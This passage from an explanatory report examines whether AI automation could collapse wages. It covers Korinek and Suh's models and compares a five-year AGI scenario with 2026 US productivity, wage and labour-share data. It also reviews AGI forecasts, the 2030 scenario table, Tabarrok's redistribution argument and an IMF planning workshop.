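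In another extension, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can do. When the automation frontier passes a worker's limit, that worker's wage falls to what a machine earns, while people with rarer skills continue to gain. Even if some work always remains for humans, a shrinking group of these people could earn ever more while almost everyone else's wages collapsed. The loss is greatest for people who were highly productive at work that has just been automated.

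The arithmetic supports Korinek's claim that the gains could compensate workers. In the fixed-capital example, each worker's wage falls by 0.90. Capital income rises from 0.73 to 2.30, of which 0.46 replaces worn-out machines, leaving 1.84. A 49 percent tax on the remainder would restore the old wage. Owners would keep 0.94, more than three times their previous net income of 0.27.

However, the tax would slow the boom. It would cut the return on saving from 40 to about 20 percent a year, and under the household's saving rule, keeping the tax at its initial rate permanently would reduce long-run growth from 18 to about 8 percent. The rate could come down later, because a 25 percent tax would fund the same compensation once capital had doubled. But that compensation would only restore workers' old wage. The rate would have to stay higher for them to share in the growth as well.

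Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. The comparison with land is only partly right, because land exists whatever its owner is paid, but data centres have to be built. A government also has to be able to tax the income it wants to share. If the machines that replace a country's workers are abroad and foreign-owned, the world could still afford to compensate those workers, but their government might have very little to tax.

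## Is the economy on the five-year path?

If the five years began when Korinek published his article, the economy was not on the five-year path in December 2026. AI's abilities had grown very quickly, but firms still used it for only a small part of the work people do. American data showed nothing like the scenario's collapse in wages or surge in output.

### Three years in

If the five years began at publication, they end in December 2028, and the simulated collapse in wages would come about now. This is a rough check, not a test of a forecast, because neither the article nor the 2024 paper gives a start date, and the model assumes firms adopt each new capability immediately.

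This check is rough, but it shows a large gap. By the middle of the five-year scenario, mid-2026 on this clock, machines have taken over half of the tasks that people did at the start. Korinek and colleagues estimate that at that point people used AI to a significant extent on 14 percent of the economy's work, measured by pay, and they assume that AI did those tasks one time in ten. Together, these figures put AI's share of the work at 1.4 percent. The researchers call the 14 percent conservative, partly because it comes from late-2025 data and gives only half weight to AI that assists a worker. But even if AI had done those tasks every time, its share would have been 14 percent, still far below half.

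### Korinek's four indicators

Korinek suggested in 2023 that governments watch technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption by firms, and statistics on productivity and work. He considered benchmarks the most direct measure of what AI can do and expected the economic statistics to change last.

Of the evidence, benchmark results come closest to the five-year scenario. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. If scores kept rising by the same number of points each month, they would reach 100 percent in mid-2028, inside the five-year window. But the remaining projects may well be the hardest, and a freelance project delivered by computer is easier to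 automate than a whole job. The index also leaves out physical work.

Investment has also grown quickly. Korinek told Cole in September 2026 that it had multiplied by 2.5 in each of the past two years, and that the sums going into data centres would be hard to justify if AI stayed where it was a year earlier. Investors are therefore betting on further progress, which is weaker evidence for the five-year path than progress itself. The amounts are also small compared with those in the model's five-year scenario, where the economy invests 56 percent of its output in the long run. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026. That is roughly 2.4 percent of American GDP, and some of it goes abroad or to things other than AI.

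AI adoption lags well behind. Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. Counting firms overstates how much work AI does, because a firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks and only some of the time.

### What the economic statistics show

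Output per hour in American business rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the 2 percent annual growth in the business-as-usual scenario. In the five-year scenario, output per worker rises 16 percent in the first year even if the economy builds no extra machines. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

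Hourly pay after inflation fell 0.7 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. In the fixed-capital calculation, wages have fallen by 64 percent by about this point. The business-as-usual scenario does not fit perfectly either, because wages there rise roughly in line with output. Inflation probably explains more of the mismatch than automation does. In November, hourly pay was 3 percent higher than a year earlier, while prices were about 3.7 percent higher, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

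The labour share gives the scenario a little more support. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI might reshape the economy* that it hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter. Automation would lower the labour share, but the American share had been falling for decades before firms began to use generative AI. In the fixed-capital version of the five-year scenario, the share drops from 66 to 18 percent in under three years.

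Unemployment is a poor test of the original model, in which everyone who loses a job immediately takes another at whatever it pays. The American rate fell to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, took the figures as a sign that employers were running out of people to hire, which would mean that labour was still scarce. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The largest losses were in leisure and hospitality, where much of the work is physical, while AI investment helped manufacturers add jobs.

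National averages could hide damage to the occupations that use AI most. Korinek and colleagues describe the labour-market effects so far as relatively muted, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. Korinek said in his interview with Cole, "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet." He thought companies were still working out how to use the tools, and productivity in office work was hard to measure.

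The lack of a visible effect in the statistics counts against a five-year transition that began in 2023, but hardly at all against one that begins now. In the newer model by Korinek and colleagues, even the mildest and most extreme scenarios differ little until 2027. A five-year transition starting in late 2026 would bring the collapse in wages around the end of 2029 and full automation in 2031.

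### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. At an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop in December 2025, participants reported that some people in the technology industry considered even 8 to 10 years a conservative estimate. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "San Francisco Consensus". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030.

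Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, three years before the twenty-year scenario would end if it began in 2023. But Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the experts' median was 2050 and the forecasters' was 2047.

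Financial markets provide another forecast. If investors expected very rapid growth soon, long-term interest rates after inflation should rise, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Barhoumi and colleagues found little evidence of this in interest rates. Full automation by 2028 is possible, but it is not the central expectation across these forecasts.

### Korinek's scenarios for 2030

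Korinek's newer scenarios do not require AGI. He and his colleagues published them in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, an arm of his employer, Anthropic. The scenarios divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62 percent of workers and are exposed to AI, and those in other occupations, such as construction and transport, who are not directly exposed.

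The scenarios, which have no assigned probabilities, differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces the worker. They also differ in how many new tasks appear and how hard it is to change occupation. The table shows the results for the start of 2030, with changes measured against a path without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
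|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

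In the extreme scenario, growth is close to the 18 percent a year of the original AGI scenarios, yet the average wage rises, mainly because automation is only partial. AI is involved in 30 percent of the work and replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, so people lose about 27 percent of their tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, with capital at its starting level, people would have to lose about 54 percent of their tasks before labour stopped being scarce.

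Wages would not collapse in the older model with these inputs either. If people lose 27 percent of their tasks and capital stays fixed, the wage falls 21 percent below its starting level. If capital grows by 56 percent, as in the extreme scenario, the wage ends up 25 percent above its starting level. The two models differ in many details, but their results differ mostly because of how much work machines take over.

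Without rapid advances in robots, people in the other occupations keep their tasks, and their work becomes more valuable as output grows. The analysis stops at 2030, largely because it does not model robotics. People still do about half of today's cognitive work at that point, so the extreme scenario does not show where wages would settle if automation continued.

Job-search frictions also raise the average wage, which counts only people who still have jobs. Firms are slow to cut pay, so they lay people off instead, and displaced office workers take time to find other work. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. About 8 percent fewer people work than without AI, and those with jobs earn 9.7 percent more on average. Total labour income is therefore almost unchanged, at 0.5 percent above the path without AI.

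If wages adjusted immediately, the average wage would be only 1.6 percent higher. Cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower, but few cognitive workers would be unemployed. For these workers, this version looks much more like the original wage collapse.

### Capital still decides the outcome

In the 2026 model, wages also depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. If the supply of capital responds slowly to the extra demand, the price of renting it rises and its owners take more of the gains. Each 1 percent rise in that price lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent.

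This is why the average wage in the extreme scenario can be from 9.2 percent below the path without AI to 30.1 percent above it, even though GDP is 21 to 43 percent higher in all these cases. In the substantial scenario, the average wage ranges from 1.6 percent below that path to 5.6 percent above it.

The 9.7 percent increase in the main version assumes a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues justify this by pointing out that AI work relies heavily on computing capacity, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. But participants in the IMF workshop named energy, grid capacity and data centres among the main bottlenecks. If these bottlenecks delayed construction for long, wages would end up nearer the bottom of the range.

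### Could the gains compensate the losers?

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore those workers' income to what it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, together cost roughly that much. The researchers know of no precedent for compensation on this scale after a technological change.

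Compensating workers is much harder when AI replaces many of them but saves little on each task. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent while labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the authors make the adjustment look too difficult. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he emphasises that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth as much as before, as it is in the extreme scenario. He ran the authors' code over ten years and found that workers as a group would need a transfer only in the modest scenario. Individual occupations could also shrink without mass retraining, as older accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead.

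He suggests funding part of the compensation by shifting taxes from wages to consumption. Owners of capital consume too, so when labour receives 45 percent of income, each dollar of tax shifted saves workers about 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP. He also cites large past payments. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery.

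His point about labour's share holds in the extreme scenario but not under full automation, where labour income itself collapses. His ten-year calculation also runs well past 2030, when robots could begin to take the jobs that displaced office workers had moved into. He concedes that retirement and new entrants would not help much by 2030.

The tax shift would give most relief to people who still earn wages, including those whose pay had risen by a third. He accepts that the unemployed would also need payments. His precedents fall short of 9 percent of GDP a year. One was temporary, and the other was a one-time settlement paid to property owners rather than to people who had lost their jobs.

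### The IMF's planning exercise

The IMF has tried something close to the stress test that Korinek proposed in its magazine. In December 2025 it held a workshop with a University of Virginia initiative that he leads. About 50 IMF staff and outside experts discussed two five-year paths. In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. On the baseline path, regulation, public resistance, skills gaps and infrastructure shortages slow the use of AI. On the "runaway" path, firms adopt it quickly throughout the economy and many workers lose their jobs.

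Barhoumi and colleagues report that both paths would strain public finances. Taxes on wages would bring in less just as more people needed support, so governments would have to rely more on taxing capital and rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. Social insurance tied to a job would protect fewer people. Participants discussed separating benefits from employment and, for more extreme cases, a universal basic income.

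These conclusions are informed judgements from group discussion rather than measurements. Slower adoption would give governments more time, but on the baseline path the pressure on budgets would still build gradually and persist.
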